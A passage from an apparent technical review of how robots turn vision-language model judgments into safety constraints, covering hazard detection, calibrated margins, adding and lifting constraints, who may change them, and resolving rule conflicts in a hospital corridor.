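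The researchers chose GPT-4o for the robot experiments because GPT-6 cost more than four times as much. Every version they tried refused all 96 tasks that it should have refused. GPT-4o also refused 141 of 183 acceptable tasks when given a written description of the scene and no functions, 54 when given the description and the functions, and none when given the image and the functions.

Recognising the hazard still did not ensure safe motion. In simulations of the three tasks with avoidable hazards, the full system completed the task safely in 80%, 60% and 58% of runs, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% for a filter that only avoided obstacles. All these results come from just nine scenarios, three of which contained no hazard.

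### Scores, comparisons and needless caution

CORE's regions are either safe or unsafe, but a VLM can also rate danger on a scale. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) presents ROAM, a system for four-legged robots. Its VLM assigns each kind of surface or object a risk between 0 and 1, for example low for a gravel path, moderate for the grass beside it and high for water. The robot can then step onto the grass when the path is blocked. On a 10.1-kilometre mountain hike, it walked without human help 96.7% of the time. Both major interventions took place at construction sites. In one, the VLM correctly named a fence, but another component failed to find it in the image and the robot walked into it.

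*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reduces the VLM's output further, to a single caution score for the whole image, and uses that score to adjust a CBF. The controller keeps running while the VLM computes the next score. The score can make the robot more careful but doesn't locate hazards, such as a wet floor on one side of a corridor.

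Scores can also be too similar to show a planner which place to avoid. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) reports this weakness in 1,350 simulated planning problems, where a language model that rated places one at a time gave most of them similarly high ratings. The paper's planner, CoRS, uses two simpler judgments, which are whether avoiding a place is worth a detour and which of two places the robot should avoid more. These judgments produce a ranking that depends on the instruction. A robot carrying a full tray gives priority to avoiding a wet floor, while one that makes noise as it works gives priority to avoiding a resting person.

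The hospital results show how hard it is to avoid both kinds of error. A critical place is one that the robot must never cross, such as the floor beneath a worker on a ladder:

| Planner | Fully correct route | Crossed a critical place | Took a needless detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 34.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Avoid every marked place | 44.4% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Separate scores | 64.4% | 9.5% | 72.0% |
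| CoRS | 81.3% | 0% | 48.7% |

Uniform caution was also unsafe. When the robot could not avoid every marked place, that planner could not select the less dangerous one, so it crossed a critical place in a quarter of the relevant cases. CoRS crossed no critical places in the hospital, but it took a detour in almost half the cases where the researchers judged one unnecessary.

A stronger model did not reliably reduce needless detours. CoRS used Claude Haiku 4.5 for its judgements and took needless detours in 38% of the relevant cases across all three environments. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered this to 18%, but the larger Claude Opus 5 raised it to 43%, even though it agreed most with the researchers about which of two places was worse. Better descriptions of the scene helped far more. When Endo and colleagues replaced the VLM's descriptions with the texts they had generated the images from, needless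 detours fell to 6%, and the share of correct routes rose from 79% to 95%.

In one case, a cleaning sign stood on a dry floor. The VLM's description included the sign but not the dry tiles beneath it, so CoRS treated the floor as wet and took a detour. Given the same description, Opus 5 inferred a film of water too thin to see and chose a detour twice as long as necessary. That may be sensible for a robot with fragile specimens and time to spare, but it would slow many deliveries in a hospital where cleaners leave their signs out all day.

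Sometimes an image doesn't show whether an action is safe. Tsai and colleagues suggest that if a robot can't tell whether a lamp cord passes through the handle of a pitcher, it should look from another angle or ask the user before moving the lamp. Similarly, the delivery robot at the sign could stop at a safe distance, take a closer image of the tiles and call a member of staff if the tiles still look doubtful.

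## Locating constraints in space and allowing for perception errors

A person can tell roughly where not to walk from AROUND(wet_floor_sign), but a control barrier function requires a boundary in metres. CORE's grounding stage computes that boundary from the camera image and depth measurements. An error in either can put the boundary in the wrong place, even when the VLM has identified the right constraint.

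### From words to a boundary

Ravichandran and colleagues draw the boundary in six steps:

1. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each object and surface the VLM has named, such as the sign and the floor.
2. The program widens the sign's outline with a brush 50 pixels wide. For BETWEEN(traffic_cone), it instead fills the shape that a string stretched around the cones would enclose. It then removes all unsafe pixels from the safe ones.
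3. A depth camera supplies the distance to each pixel, and the program calculates the corresponding point in the room.
4. The program sorts the points into floor cells 20 centimetres wide and keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points in each.
5. It treats a cell as safe if at least half of its points are safe.
6. It sets the barrier function h to the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside.

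Suppose a cell near the sign has 3 safe points and 2 unsafe ones. The safe share is 3/5 = 0.6, which passes the threshold of 0.5, so the robot is allowed to drive there. A threshold of 0.8 would close the cell, but it would also close a dry cell in which one reading in four was wrong.

The running count also makes the map slow to correct. Suppose each image adds ten points to the cell. If the VLM misses the sign in one image and recognises it in the next, the cell has ten safe points and ten unsafe ones, and it still passes. The cell closes only after the VLM recognises the sign in a third image.

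The program widens the outline in pixels, so the added width in metres varies with the camera and the distance, even though the width of the water does not. The brush adds about 25 pixels on each side of the sign. With the simulated camera, that is 27 centimetres when the sign is 3 metres away and 64 centimetres when it is 7 metres away. With the real robot's camera, which magnifies more, it is 14 and 32 centimetres at the same distances. An engineer could avoid this variation by drawing the ring in metres on the floor grid, after step 3.

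CORE discards points closer than 3 metres, because close obstacles hide too much of the scene from the VLM, and points beyond 7 metres, where depth measurements get worse. A floor cell on the robot's path therefore collects points only while the robot is between 7 and 3 metres away. If a cleaner puts down a sign 2 metres ahead of the robot, the sign does not enter the map.

### Missed, misplaced and phantom objects

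Grounding errors have different effects depending on their type:

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object missed | The software overlooks the wet-floor sign | The robot drives through the water |
| Object misplaced | A depth error puts the sign a metre too far left | The robot avoids dry floor and drives through some of the water |
| Phantom obstacle | Depth noise adds points to an empty corridor | The robot stops or takes a detour |
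| Relation missed | The software finds every cone but not the line they form | The robot drives between two cones |

Driving simulations give some idea of how dangerous these errors can be. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction, about half of them with altered information reaching the car's controller. Missing a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, losing a whole region of the view by 4.9, shifting vehicles to the wrong angle by 2.5, and a delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds by 1.8. Errors in the vehicles' distance from the junction had no clear effect on collisions.

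Phantom vehicles also raised the odds by a factor of 2.2, presumably because a car that adjusts its speed for an imaginary vehicle can end up in front of a real one. A slow indoor robot can more often just stop. In CORE's simulations, "ghost obstacles" from depth noise blocked the robot on safe routes but caused no harm.

### The lamp and the pitcher

More accurate positions don't help if the software misses a relation between objects, such as the lamp cord caught on the glass pitcher in the example from Tsai and colleagues. The lamp and pitcher could stand in the same places on two tables, with the cord passing through the pitcher's handle on the first and lying just behind it on the second. A rule based on the distances between the arm, the lamp and the pitcher would have to treat both tables alike, even though moving the lamp is safe only on the second. CORE's predicates can't express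 the difference either, because each refers to only one kind of object.

Once the robot knows that the cord is caught, it can use a distance limit again. If the cord has 15 centimetres of slack, the robot can move the lamp that far, or it can free the cord first. If the robot misses the relation, Tsai and colleagues call it a grounding failure. If the robot has recorded the relation and still pulls the pitcher over, it has failed to predict what the cord will do, form the right constraint or enforce it. A better view of the table would not correct these faults.

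### What CORE's theorem promises

Ravichandran and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region that CORE has not detected. The proof starts from a detection function m(r), the probability that one new look detects an unsafe region r metres away. If the looks are independent, the probability that k looks all miss the region is (1 − m)ᵏ. With m = 0.75, this probability is 25% for one look, 6.25% for two and about 1.6% for three.

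The theorem combines these probabilities with distance in a danger score, c / (r + ℓ), where r is now the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe region. With the paper's values, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the score is 0.24 at 4 metres, 1 at 0.9 metres and 10 when the robot reaches the region. For a 10% risk limit, the robot has to look often enough, or drive slowly enough, to keep the expected score at 1 or below. Because the score is 10 at the region, this means the robot reaches it in at most one case in ten. Ville's inequality extends the limit from a single moment to the whole trip, provided the expected score doesn't rise as the robot moves.

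In some environments, the VLM may keep missing a hazard even after repeated observations. The theorem allows for this by setting aside a share of the total risk, which is one third according to the paper's main text. With a total risk of 10%, 3.3 percentage points go to the worst environments and 6.7 to misses elsewhere.

But the appendix derives the 90% certificate by assuming that CORE detects at least 75% of unsafe regions in every environment. The 75% is a cautious estimate based on the 85% measured on test images, but the researchers describe the assumption that it holds everywhere as "not conservative". If the VLM instead failed completely in a quarter of environments and worked perfectly in the rest, the certificate would fall to 75%, and extra looks would not raise it.

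The certificate guarantees that at least 90% of trips will avoid every unsafe region, if the assumptions hold. A hospital robot that made 100 trips a day could enter an unsafe region on ten of them and still meet that guarantee. Ravichandran and colleagues cite CORE's success rate of about 93% on unsafe tasks as support, but with 30 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. The calculation also treats a single detection as enough, whereas CORE's map may need several to outweigh earlier misses.

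### How far the robot travels between looks

The certificate assumes 4 metres of safe floor at the start, a top speed of 0.35 metres per second and about 3 seconds per look, so the robot gets three looks before it could reach an undetected hazard. In the full system, the VLM took 4.4 seconds on average and grounding took another 0.8 seconds. If these steps run one after the other, the robot travels 1.8 metres per look and gets only two looks. The chance that both miss the hazard is 6.25% if the looks are independent, which is below 10% but leaves a much smaller margin than three looks would.

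A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second would do worse, because it could reach the hazard before a second answer arrives. Even at 4.1 seconds per answer, with no time for grounding, it would travel 4.1 metres between answers, more than the 4 metres assumed safe. At half the speed, the VLM could check for the hazard about twice. It missed 15% of unsafe regions in the image test, so if its errors were independent, both checks would miss the hazard 0.15² = 2.25% of the time.

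Successive misses are correlated, because the glare or clutter that hides a sign in one image is usually still there four seconds later. Suppose the VLM misses every sign in the tenth of places with the worst glare and 5.6% of signs elsewhere. Its average miss rate is still 15%, but it misses a sign on both of two looks 10.3% of the time, and on all of ten looks 10% of the time.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this concern with simulations of a car following another vehicle. Once the software detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, detecting it more often no longer helped. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. An engineer testing a hospital robot should therefore record both how often it misses a sign and how long each miss lasts.

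Slowing the robot down is the simplest remedy, but a 200-metre trip takes nine and a half minutes at 0.35 metres per second, compared with just over three at 1 metre per second. A faster model isn't necessarily better. Gemma 3 12B needs 2.2 seconds per image, so a robot moving at half a metre per second gets three looks, but the model misses 33% of unsafe regions. If the looks were independent, all three would miss an unsafe region 3.6% of the time, which is more often than two looks with the larger model.

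Neither remedy is enough for people, because they move while the VLM is processing the image. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 8 metres in the 5.2 seconds between an image and the updated boundary. To keep its distance from people, the robot also needs a faster sensor and a simple rule such as the protective separation distance.

### Calibrated margins

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn measured perception errors into a safety margin. Suppose engineers test an object detector in 19 rooms. In each room, they record how far they would have to enlarge the detector's boxes to cover every object from every viewpoint. They then use the 18th smallest of the 19 distances as the margin. If a new room comes from the same population, the probability that it needs a larger margin is at most 10%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

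*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a four-legged robot walking among chairs. Meeting a target of 85% required extending the boxes by 0.73 metres, and the robot was safe in 90% of 30 real trials. When the method was calibrated on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one, the margin was 0.02 metres and the robot hit a chair in half the trials.

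Using the worst viewpoint also means the looks do not have to be independent. If every enlarged box contains the object, the area where the boxes overlap does too, and the robot can treat only that area as occupied. Extra looks then reduce the space lost to the margin, which matters in a corridor 2 metres wide, where a chair 0.5 metres wide and a margin of 0.73 metres leave only 0.77 metres for the robot.

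A similar method could help AEGIS, whose proof assumes that its ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the object. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge obstacle ellipsoids before a safety controller uses them. However, no practical margin will cover a sign that the detector missed altogether.

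Conformal prediction can also handle uncertainty about what an object is. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) required a simulated robot to stay at least 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. Each cell of the robot's map holds a probability for every label. The planner considers every label whose probability is above a minimum set by calibration, and keeps the largest distance that any of those labels requires.

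For example, suppose a person stands half hidden by a tree, and the map gives probabilities of 70% for a tree, 18% for free space and 12% for a person. If the minimum is 10%, the robot stays 4 metres away. A planner that used only the most likely label would approach to half a metre. These are the results in 61 test environments, with a target of 90% for the first two planners:

| Planner | True label always considered | Goal reached safely | Average path |
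|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated labels | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Map's own probabilities taken as correct | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The calibrated planner was much safer, but its paths were almost 50% longer than those of the planner that trusted the most likely label. When the researchers changed the lighting and the number and position of the trees, the labels the planner considered included the true one in only 80.3% of environments, though the robot still reached its goal safely in 93.4%. The guarantee doesn't cover objects that the sensor never registers.

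*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that conformal guarantees need representative data and usually hold only on average over a set of conditions. As with the error rates of learned filters, a good average could hide frequent failures in one kind of place, such as beside glass doors.

### Another viewpoint

A robot can learn more about a sign by moving sideways than by driving straight towards it, which produces a series of similar images. Moving sideways can remove the glare or reveal what an object was hiding. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks a VLM the same yes-or-no question in five different wordings. If the answers disagree, or if the VLM judges the view insufficient, it suggests a direction and the robot takes another image from there.

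In 100 real trials of household tasks, such as cutting a lemon, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% for a system that did not move for a better view. The two systems also differed in other ways, and the trials measured task success rather than safety. When the robot has used up its permitted viewpoints, it accepts the majority answer, however uncertain. For the lamp, Tsai and colleagues recommend that the robot instead keep a constraint that is safe whether or not the cord is caught, or postpone the move.

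*Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a robot moving to get a better view may come too close to a person or an obstacle. If another look is unlikely to change the decision, it may be better to stop, retreat or ask someone for help.

### Treating unknown space as unsafe

The safe share of a floor cell with no points is 0/0, which is undefined, so the engineer must choose a default. Dixit and colleagues divide the floor into free, occupied and unknown areas, and their robot plans only through areas it has established as free. Sundarsingh and colleagues instead assume that a cell within sensor range is free if the sensor registers nothing there. This assumption lets the robot keep moving, but a sensor fault can then make an obstacle look like open floor.

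Treating unknown space as unsafe would not have prevented CORE's failure with the wet-floor sign, because the VLM had classified the floor as safe and the map didn't show it as unknown. To prevent the failure, the software would have had to mark the floor as unknown because the VLM's answer was uncertain. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't do this, because its uncertainty model uses an average error rate instead of estimating how reliable the VLM's answer is for each image.

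## Adding, changing and lifting constraints during operation

If CORE's camera misses a wet-floor sign, the cleaner who put it there could tell the robot to keep away. The robot's software must then add a constraint while the robot is moving and lift it once the floor is dry. If temporary constraints were never lifted, the robot would eventually have no corridor left to use. Researchers have tested several ways of adding constraints but very few of lifting them.

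### Adding a constraint by voice

Santos and colleagues built their system around a Hamilton-Jacobi filter. The robot starts with a failure set taken from its map, which contains walls and furniture, and with a value function V computed in advance. Suppose someone says, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." The system responds in four steps:

1. An object detector called OWLv2 searches the camera image for whatever the command describes and draws a box around it.
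2. The program uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor. It ignores distant pixels, which might wrongly mark free floor as forbidden.
3. It adds this patch of floor to the failure set.
4. It recomputes V, starting from the old V.

Starting the computation from the old V usually saves time, because a new patch mainly affects nearby states. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proved that when the failure set grows, this gives the same final result as starting from scratch. But until the computation finishes, V can be too high, so the filter may still accept an action that leads into the new patch.

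Santos and colleagues simulated one home with a workout area and another with an expensive rug in the hallway. A filter that covered only mapped obstacles let the robot drive over both. When the planner was given the new constraint but had no filter, the robot collided with something in the first home, and in the second it slowed down and then crossed the rug. Only the filter that included the spoken constraint kept the robot within all the constraints, and it overrode the planner for 24% of the first trip and 62% of the second. The same filter kept a real wheeled robot out of a taped-off area, and the robot reached the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that cut through the area. The study reports one outcome for each method and scene, so it doesn't show how often the filter would fail.

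The timing of the command also matters. In the workout scene, the command came 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the trip, and updating V took 3 seconds. The command at 12 seconds came too late to keep the robot out, and the filter could only steer it out again as fast as possible. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 3 metres during such an update and then need another metre to brake, so the cleaner would have to speak while the robot was at least 4 metres from the water. As a simple precaution, the robot could start braking as soon as it recognises a safety command and wait for the new filter before driving on.

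Vague wording enlarged the forbidden area. When the command named the "floormat and weights", the area was 0.83 times its true size, so some of the workout zone remained open. Naming the "exercise station" made the area 4.04 times its true size, covering most of the room. For the rug, the wording made little difference. A cleaner who says "the lift area" instead of "the floor in front of the left lift" could close far more of the corridor than necessary.

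### Filling in a template

Many instructions don't forbid an area. For example, a nurse may ask the robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, which it can do by passing slowly. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) had GPT-4o convert each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. For the nurse's request, these might be "intent", "bed", 1.5 metres, 0.3 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second. The robot satisfies this constraint if it is outside the buffer or within both limits.

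When an instruction is ambiguous, the model outputs a clarifying question for the user. In 60 attempts at parsing instructions, it filled in the template correctly 52 times and output a clarifying question the other 8 times.

To find the bed, the system combines two segmentation models. One recognises objects by name but draws rough outlines, while the other draws accurate outlines without names. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the named object. It then builds a separate 3D model of the object for each constraint and keeps that model when the object leaves the camera's view.

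At every control step, the filter simulates 50 command sequences, selects the one with the best worst-case margin, and searches again around it, so it doesn't need a value function. The computation takes 2 milliseconds in the simpler version of the filter, so a new constraint can take effect almost as soon as the robot has located the object. However, the filter looks only a short time ahead and may miss a safe sequence, so it can't guarantee that the robot will always have a safe way to continue.

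In simulation, the researchers compared this system with a filter that only avoided obstacles:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Runs | Obeyed, Feng and colleagues | Obeyed, obstacle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | Avoid rugs | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Don't pass beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Slow down | Move slower around the bed | 30 | 93% | 17% |
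| Combined | Avoid the table and move slowly on carpet | 15 | 93% | 33% |
| General intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The robot reached its goal safely in 92% of runs with "beneath" constraints, but in only 60% with general intent, where all the failures exceeded the time limit. The researchers also tested a version of the system by Santos and colleagues with the same sampling filter. It obeyed "keep out" constraints in 70% of runs, and in 45% its oversized forbidden areas kept the robot from reaching the goal in time. In a real office, that version got stuck when told not to go under a standing desk, while the new system found another way round.

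The experiments cover a wider range of constraints than the earlier study. However, the users gave all these commands at the start of the trip and the scenes did not change, so the experiments do not test changing or lifting a constraint.

Users can also change the constraint that a learned filter enforces. The latent safety filter in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) takes a picture of the failure as an input. A user can forbid sweeping sweets into one corner of a table by showing the filter a picture of sweets there, and later switch to a different corner by replacing the picture. In 30 recorded sweeping motions with a real arm, the filter almost always kept the sweets out of the forbidden region. It also recognised a region between two others, which three separately trained filters failed to do. The user can adjust how close the sweets may come to the region without retraining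 the filter. However, the filter works only for pictures similar to those in its training data, and a new picture replaces the old constraint even if the reason for that constraint still applies.

### What it takes to lift a constraint

The system by Santos and colleagues has no way to lift a constraint, because each update adds the new patch to the old failure set. If the patch were deleted from the map, the detector would find the caution tape in the next image and add the patch again, because it receives all the commands given so far. If the user said, "You may drive over the rug again," the detector would probably find the rug and mark it as forbidden.

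A single combined map also doesn't record why an area is closed. Suppose a worker's ladder stands next to the wet floor, and one spot is 0.3 metres inside the wet area and 0.1 metres inside the closed area around the ladder. The margins are −0.3 and −0.1, and the combined map stores the lower one, −0.3. When the floor dries, the margin should rise to −0.1, because the spot is still inside the area around the ladder. A program that stored only −0.3 can't calculate the new margin, and if it reopened the whole wet area, the robot could drive under the ladder.

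The program therefore has to store each constraint separately, along with its object, reason and source. The object shows which part of the map to change, the reason shows what evidence would make the constraint unnecessary, and the source helps determine who may lift it. Feng and colleagues use separate 3D models, which would make it possible to delete one constraint without affecting the others, but their template has no field for who gave the instruction or why.

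When a constraint is lifted, a predictive filter can leave it out at the next step, but a reachability filter has to recompute V. Herbert and colleagues showed that starting from the old V is less reliable when the failure set shrinks. The old values may be too low, and the computation can converge before they rise to the correct level, so the robot avoids places that are now safe. In practice, the computation usually reached the correct values, but in one simple example it took 9.3 seconds when started from the old V, compared with 6.0 seconds from scratch.

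This delay is less dangerous than the delay when adding a constraint. While the failure set shrinks, every intermediate version of V remains conservative, so the robot can keep using the old filter until the new one is ready. The only drawback is a few seconds of unnecessary detour.

In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found a faster method for one kind of constraint, in which the robot treats all unseen space as an obstacle and opens it once a sensor shows that it is free. The program resets V only in the newly opened states, then updates their neighbours until the values stop changing. In simulation, this took about 1 second, compared with 21 to 52 seconds for a full computation, and left at most about 0.5% of states needlessly closed. The method assumes that the sensors make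 no errors within their range and that nothing in the scene moves.

Lifting a semantic constraint requires evidence that the reason for it no longer holds. A depth sensor can detect that a box no longer blocks the corridor, but not that a wet floor has dried, because it registers the floor as free space either way.

### Attempted, recorded and verified cleaning

Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth. Another task interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera can't show whether any paint remains. The robot should finish cleaning the cloth and check it, or take one known to be clean.

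One proposed test keeps the final scene the same and changes only what happened before. In one version the robot has verified that the cloth is clean, in another it was interrupted, and in a third its task record merely lists the cleaning as complete. The researchers would measure the paint left on the cloth and on a piece of white fabric. They would also put similar cloths nearby, because the restriction has to stay with the right cloth.

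A proposed "evidence-gated safety memory" would store each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to end it. To end a restriction, the robot could take a fresh look, get confirmation from someone entitled to give it, or use a physical model that is known to be reliable. Until it has such evidence, and the evidence is recent enough, it would keep obeying the restriction and either check again or ask for help.

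How a cloth was cleaned still matters even if it is inspected afterward. Suppose a complete rinse cleans the cloth nine times out of ten, and an inspection passes 98% of clean cloths and, by mistake, 10% of dirty ones. If every complete rinse ended the restriction, 10% of the released cloths would be dirty. Requiring a passed inspection as well would reduce this to about 1%. But if an interrupted rinse cleans the cloth only three times out of ten, about 19% of the cloths that then pass the same inspection would still be dirty. The robot should therefore record the interruption and require stronger evidence, such as a second rinse.

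The sanitising rule in *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also ends only with cleaning. An ordinary monitor stays in its "violated" state permanently, so *SafeManip* adds a recovery condition that resets the monitor and lets it detect further violations. On simulated robots, most kinds of violation ended almost immediately, but contamination violations lasted until sanitisation.

### Remembering hazards out of view

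A restriction doesn't help if the robot has forgotten the object it applies to. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to water a plant next to a power strip. By the time the robot is ready to pour, the strip is out of view, and an ordinary VLM planner has it water the plant anyway.

Their system, SafeMem, stores the objects it has seen and the relations between them, such as "the plant is near the power strip". Before each action, a language model checks the stored graph for hazards and can tell the planner to choose a different action. These are the average results for simulated household tasks, where safe success means completing the task and meeting its safety goal:

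| Memory | Safe success |
|---|---|
| Graph of objects and relations | 59% |
| Graph that drops objects out of view | 21% |
| No memory graph | 21% |
| List of objects without relations | 17% |
| All earlier images | 13% |

The model did worse when given every earlier image than when given no memory, so the robot needs an organised record as well as the raw information. On a real arm, SafeMem safely completed all ten runs of each of four tasks. Without the graph, the arm did so in three runs of one task and in no runs of the other three.

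SafeMem can also drop a restriction without good evidence when it updates its memory. When the robot moves an object, the program deletes that object's relations to anything out of view, because it can no longer infer them. If the robot moves the plant only a few centimetres, the warning about the power strip may disappear even though the strip is still close. SafeMem recognises objects by how much their outlines overlap between images, so if a person moves a dirty cloth while the camera points elsewhere, the program could register it as a new object with no history.

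To prevent an endless loop between the planner and the hazard check, SafeMem randomly ignores 20% of requests to replan. Following every request reduced safety violations from 35% to 18%, but it could also make the robot slower. Li and colleagues recommend that robots in more dangerous settings stop rather than ignore warnings at random. SafeMem also can't warn about a hazard it has never observed.

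### Who may change a constraint

The language systems described above do not check who is speaking, so a hurried hospital visitor could tell the robot to ignore a wet-floor sign. Tsai and colleagues argue that an owner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a model's own inference should not have the same authority, even though all of them may reach the robot as language. A guest can validly ask the robot to fetch something from a room the owner has closed, but the request doesn't lift the owner's restriction. Labels and model inferences can alert the robot to hazards without being allowed to change its rules.

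A hospital could apply this as follows:

| Source | May add | May lift |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff, in the owner's role | Constraints within their area of work | The same constraints, with suitable evidence |
| Visitor, in the guest's role | A temporary caution that staff then review | Nothing |
| Wet-floor sign | The area covered by the existing wet-floor rule | Nothing, even when someone removes the sign |
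| VLM's inference | A provisional constraint for the present scene | Nothing without confirmation |

Adding a constraint is easier than lifting one in this scheme because a mistaken addition usually only slows the robot down. But additions also need limits, because a child could close a corridor as a joke, and a forbidden area in the wrong place can conflict with another constraint or cut off the robot's escape. A constraint that a model infers should also need approval before it becomes permanent, as with rule libraries that extend themselves.

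Current VLAs generally receive one instruction and have no protected place for safety requirements. A later request may override a rule placed at the start of the prompt. Tsai and colleagues propose separate inputs for the task and the safety constraints, with a check outside the model on who may change the constraints. An authorised exception would apply to only one constraint. They point to similar methods for chatbots and software agents, but it is unclear whether the separation would survive further training, long conversations and conversion into motor commands. RoboGuard provides some experimental support for the general idea by withholding the user's request from the model that writes its constraints. However, it gives a nurse no way to change a constraint by asking.

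### A change record for the wet floor

No experiment has tested the whole process. Santos et al. and Feng et al. tested adding constraints in ordinary language. Agrawal et al. tested replacing one picture with another, Bajcsy et al. tested opening space that a sensor had found to be free, and Li et al. tested memory. Evidence-gated release and separate levels of authority are still untested proposals.

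A hospital that combined these parts could keep a record like this invented one. Constraint 16 already keeps the robot away from a ladder beside the east lift, and constraint 17 concerns the wet floor:

| Time | Who asked | What changed | What the system rechecked | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Cleaner | Added 17: keep off the wet floor by the east lift | The robot was 6 m away; the new filter was ready after 3 s | Review at 14:35; stays active until someone lifts it |
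| 14:20 | Visitor | Nothing; the system refused a request to drive through | The visitor had no authority over 17 | – |
| 14:35 | Scheduled review | Nothing; the system asked the cleaner about the floor | The sign was gone, but nobody had confirmed that the floor was dry | Next review at 14:50 |
| 14:40 | Facilities manager | Exception to 17: one urgent delivery along the left wall at 0.3 m/s | The cleaner confirmed that this strip was dry; 16 did not cover it | After one trip, or at 14:45 |
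| 14:52 | Cleaner | Lifted 17 | The cleaner had checked the same patch of floor; new images showed no water; the system recomputed the filter with 16 still active | – |

Unlike the exception, the restriction does not end automatically. If the cleaner never answered, constraint 17 would stay active and the system would keep asking, because this floor might still be wet after half an hour. After 14:52, the robot can use the corridor again, except for the area around the ladder.

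## Resolving conflicts and keeping a safe fallback

A reasonable new constraint can conflict with existing ones. For example, if a cleaner closes a wet patch of corridor, the robot may have nowhere it is allowed to stand. The robot's software therefore has to check all the constraints together whenever someone adds, changes or lifts one. If they conflict, the software needs a way to decide which one takes priority. The robot also needs a fallback action for when it can no longer continue its task safely.

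### Three checks

A set of rules is satisfiable if some course of events would meet all of them. "Never stop in front of the fire door" and "wait in front of the fire door until a porter comes" cannot both be met, wherever the robot is. Satisfiability is only weak evidence that the robot can follow the rules in practice, because they may be satisfiable only in the most convenient surroundings. For example, "keep 1 metre from people" is satisfiable because the corridor might be empty.

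A set of rules is realisable if the robot can follow them all whatever happens around it. "Keep 1 metre from people" is not realisable, because somebody can walk towards the robot faster than it can retreat.

A program can test realisability by treating it as a game between the robot and its surroundings. It first marks every state that violates a rule. It then marks each state in which a move by the surroundings would force the robot into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The rules are realisable if the robot's starting state is still unmarked. For unrestricted formulas in linear temporal logic, the worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so engineers usually allow only certain forms of rule. They also add assumptions, such as that people stop before they walk into a robot. Few rules about people would be realisable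 without such assumptions, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone breaks one, as a running child might.

The feasibility check tests viability, meaning whether the robot still has a safe way to act from its current state. Unrealisable rules can remain feasible all night if the building is empty, while adding a constraint too late can make even realisable rules infeasible. The software can check satisfiability and realisability only when the rules change, but it has to repeat the feasibility check as the robot and the people around it move.

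### A conflict in a narrow corridor

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide and 0.6 metres long is driving along a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A cleaner mops the full width of the floor behind it. A patient with a walking frame comes the other way and stops to rest. The robot can't pass, because it would leave a gap of at most 0.4 metres. Measured along the corridor, the wet floor ends at 2.2 metres, the area in front of a fire door runs from 2.5 to 3.7 metres, and the patient stands at 5 metres. The robot waits with its centre at 4 metres.

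| Rule | Where the robot's centre may be |
|---|---|
| Keep 1 m from people | Up to 3.7 m |
| Stay off the wet floor | 2.5 m or more |
| Do not block the fire door | Up to 2.2 m, or 4.0 m or more |

The robot can satisfy any two of these rules at once. In front of the fire door, it is on dry floor and far enough from the patient. On the wet floor, it is far enough from the patient and clear of the door. At 4 metres, it is on dry floor and clear of the door, but only 0.7 metres from the patient. No position satisfies all three rules, so the smallest conflicting subset contains all of them.

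That subset shows which rules somebody could relax. A program can search for it by leaving out one rule at a time. If the remaining rules still conflict, the program discards that rule. Otherwise, it puts the rule back. Suppose the robot also has a speed limit. The other three rules still conflict without it, so the program discards it. Leaving out any of those three ends the conflict, so they all stay. For 20 rules this takes 20 tests, whereas testing every combination would take over a million. If the rules contain several separate conflicts, the program finds only one of them, which may not be the smallest.

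The answer also changes with the scene. If the patient keeps walking to the 3.4-metre mark, the rules about people and the wet floor conflict with each other even without the fire-door rule, so permission to block the fire door no longer helps.

### Ranking the rules

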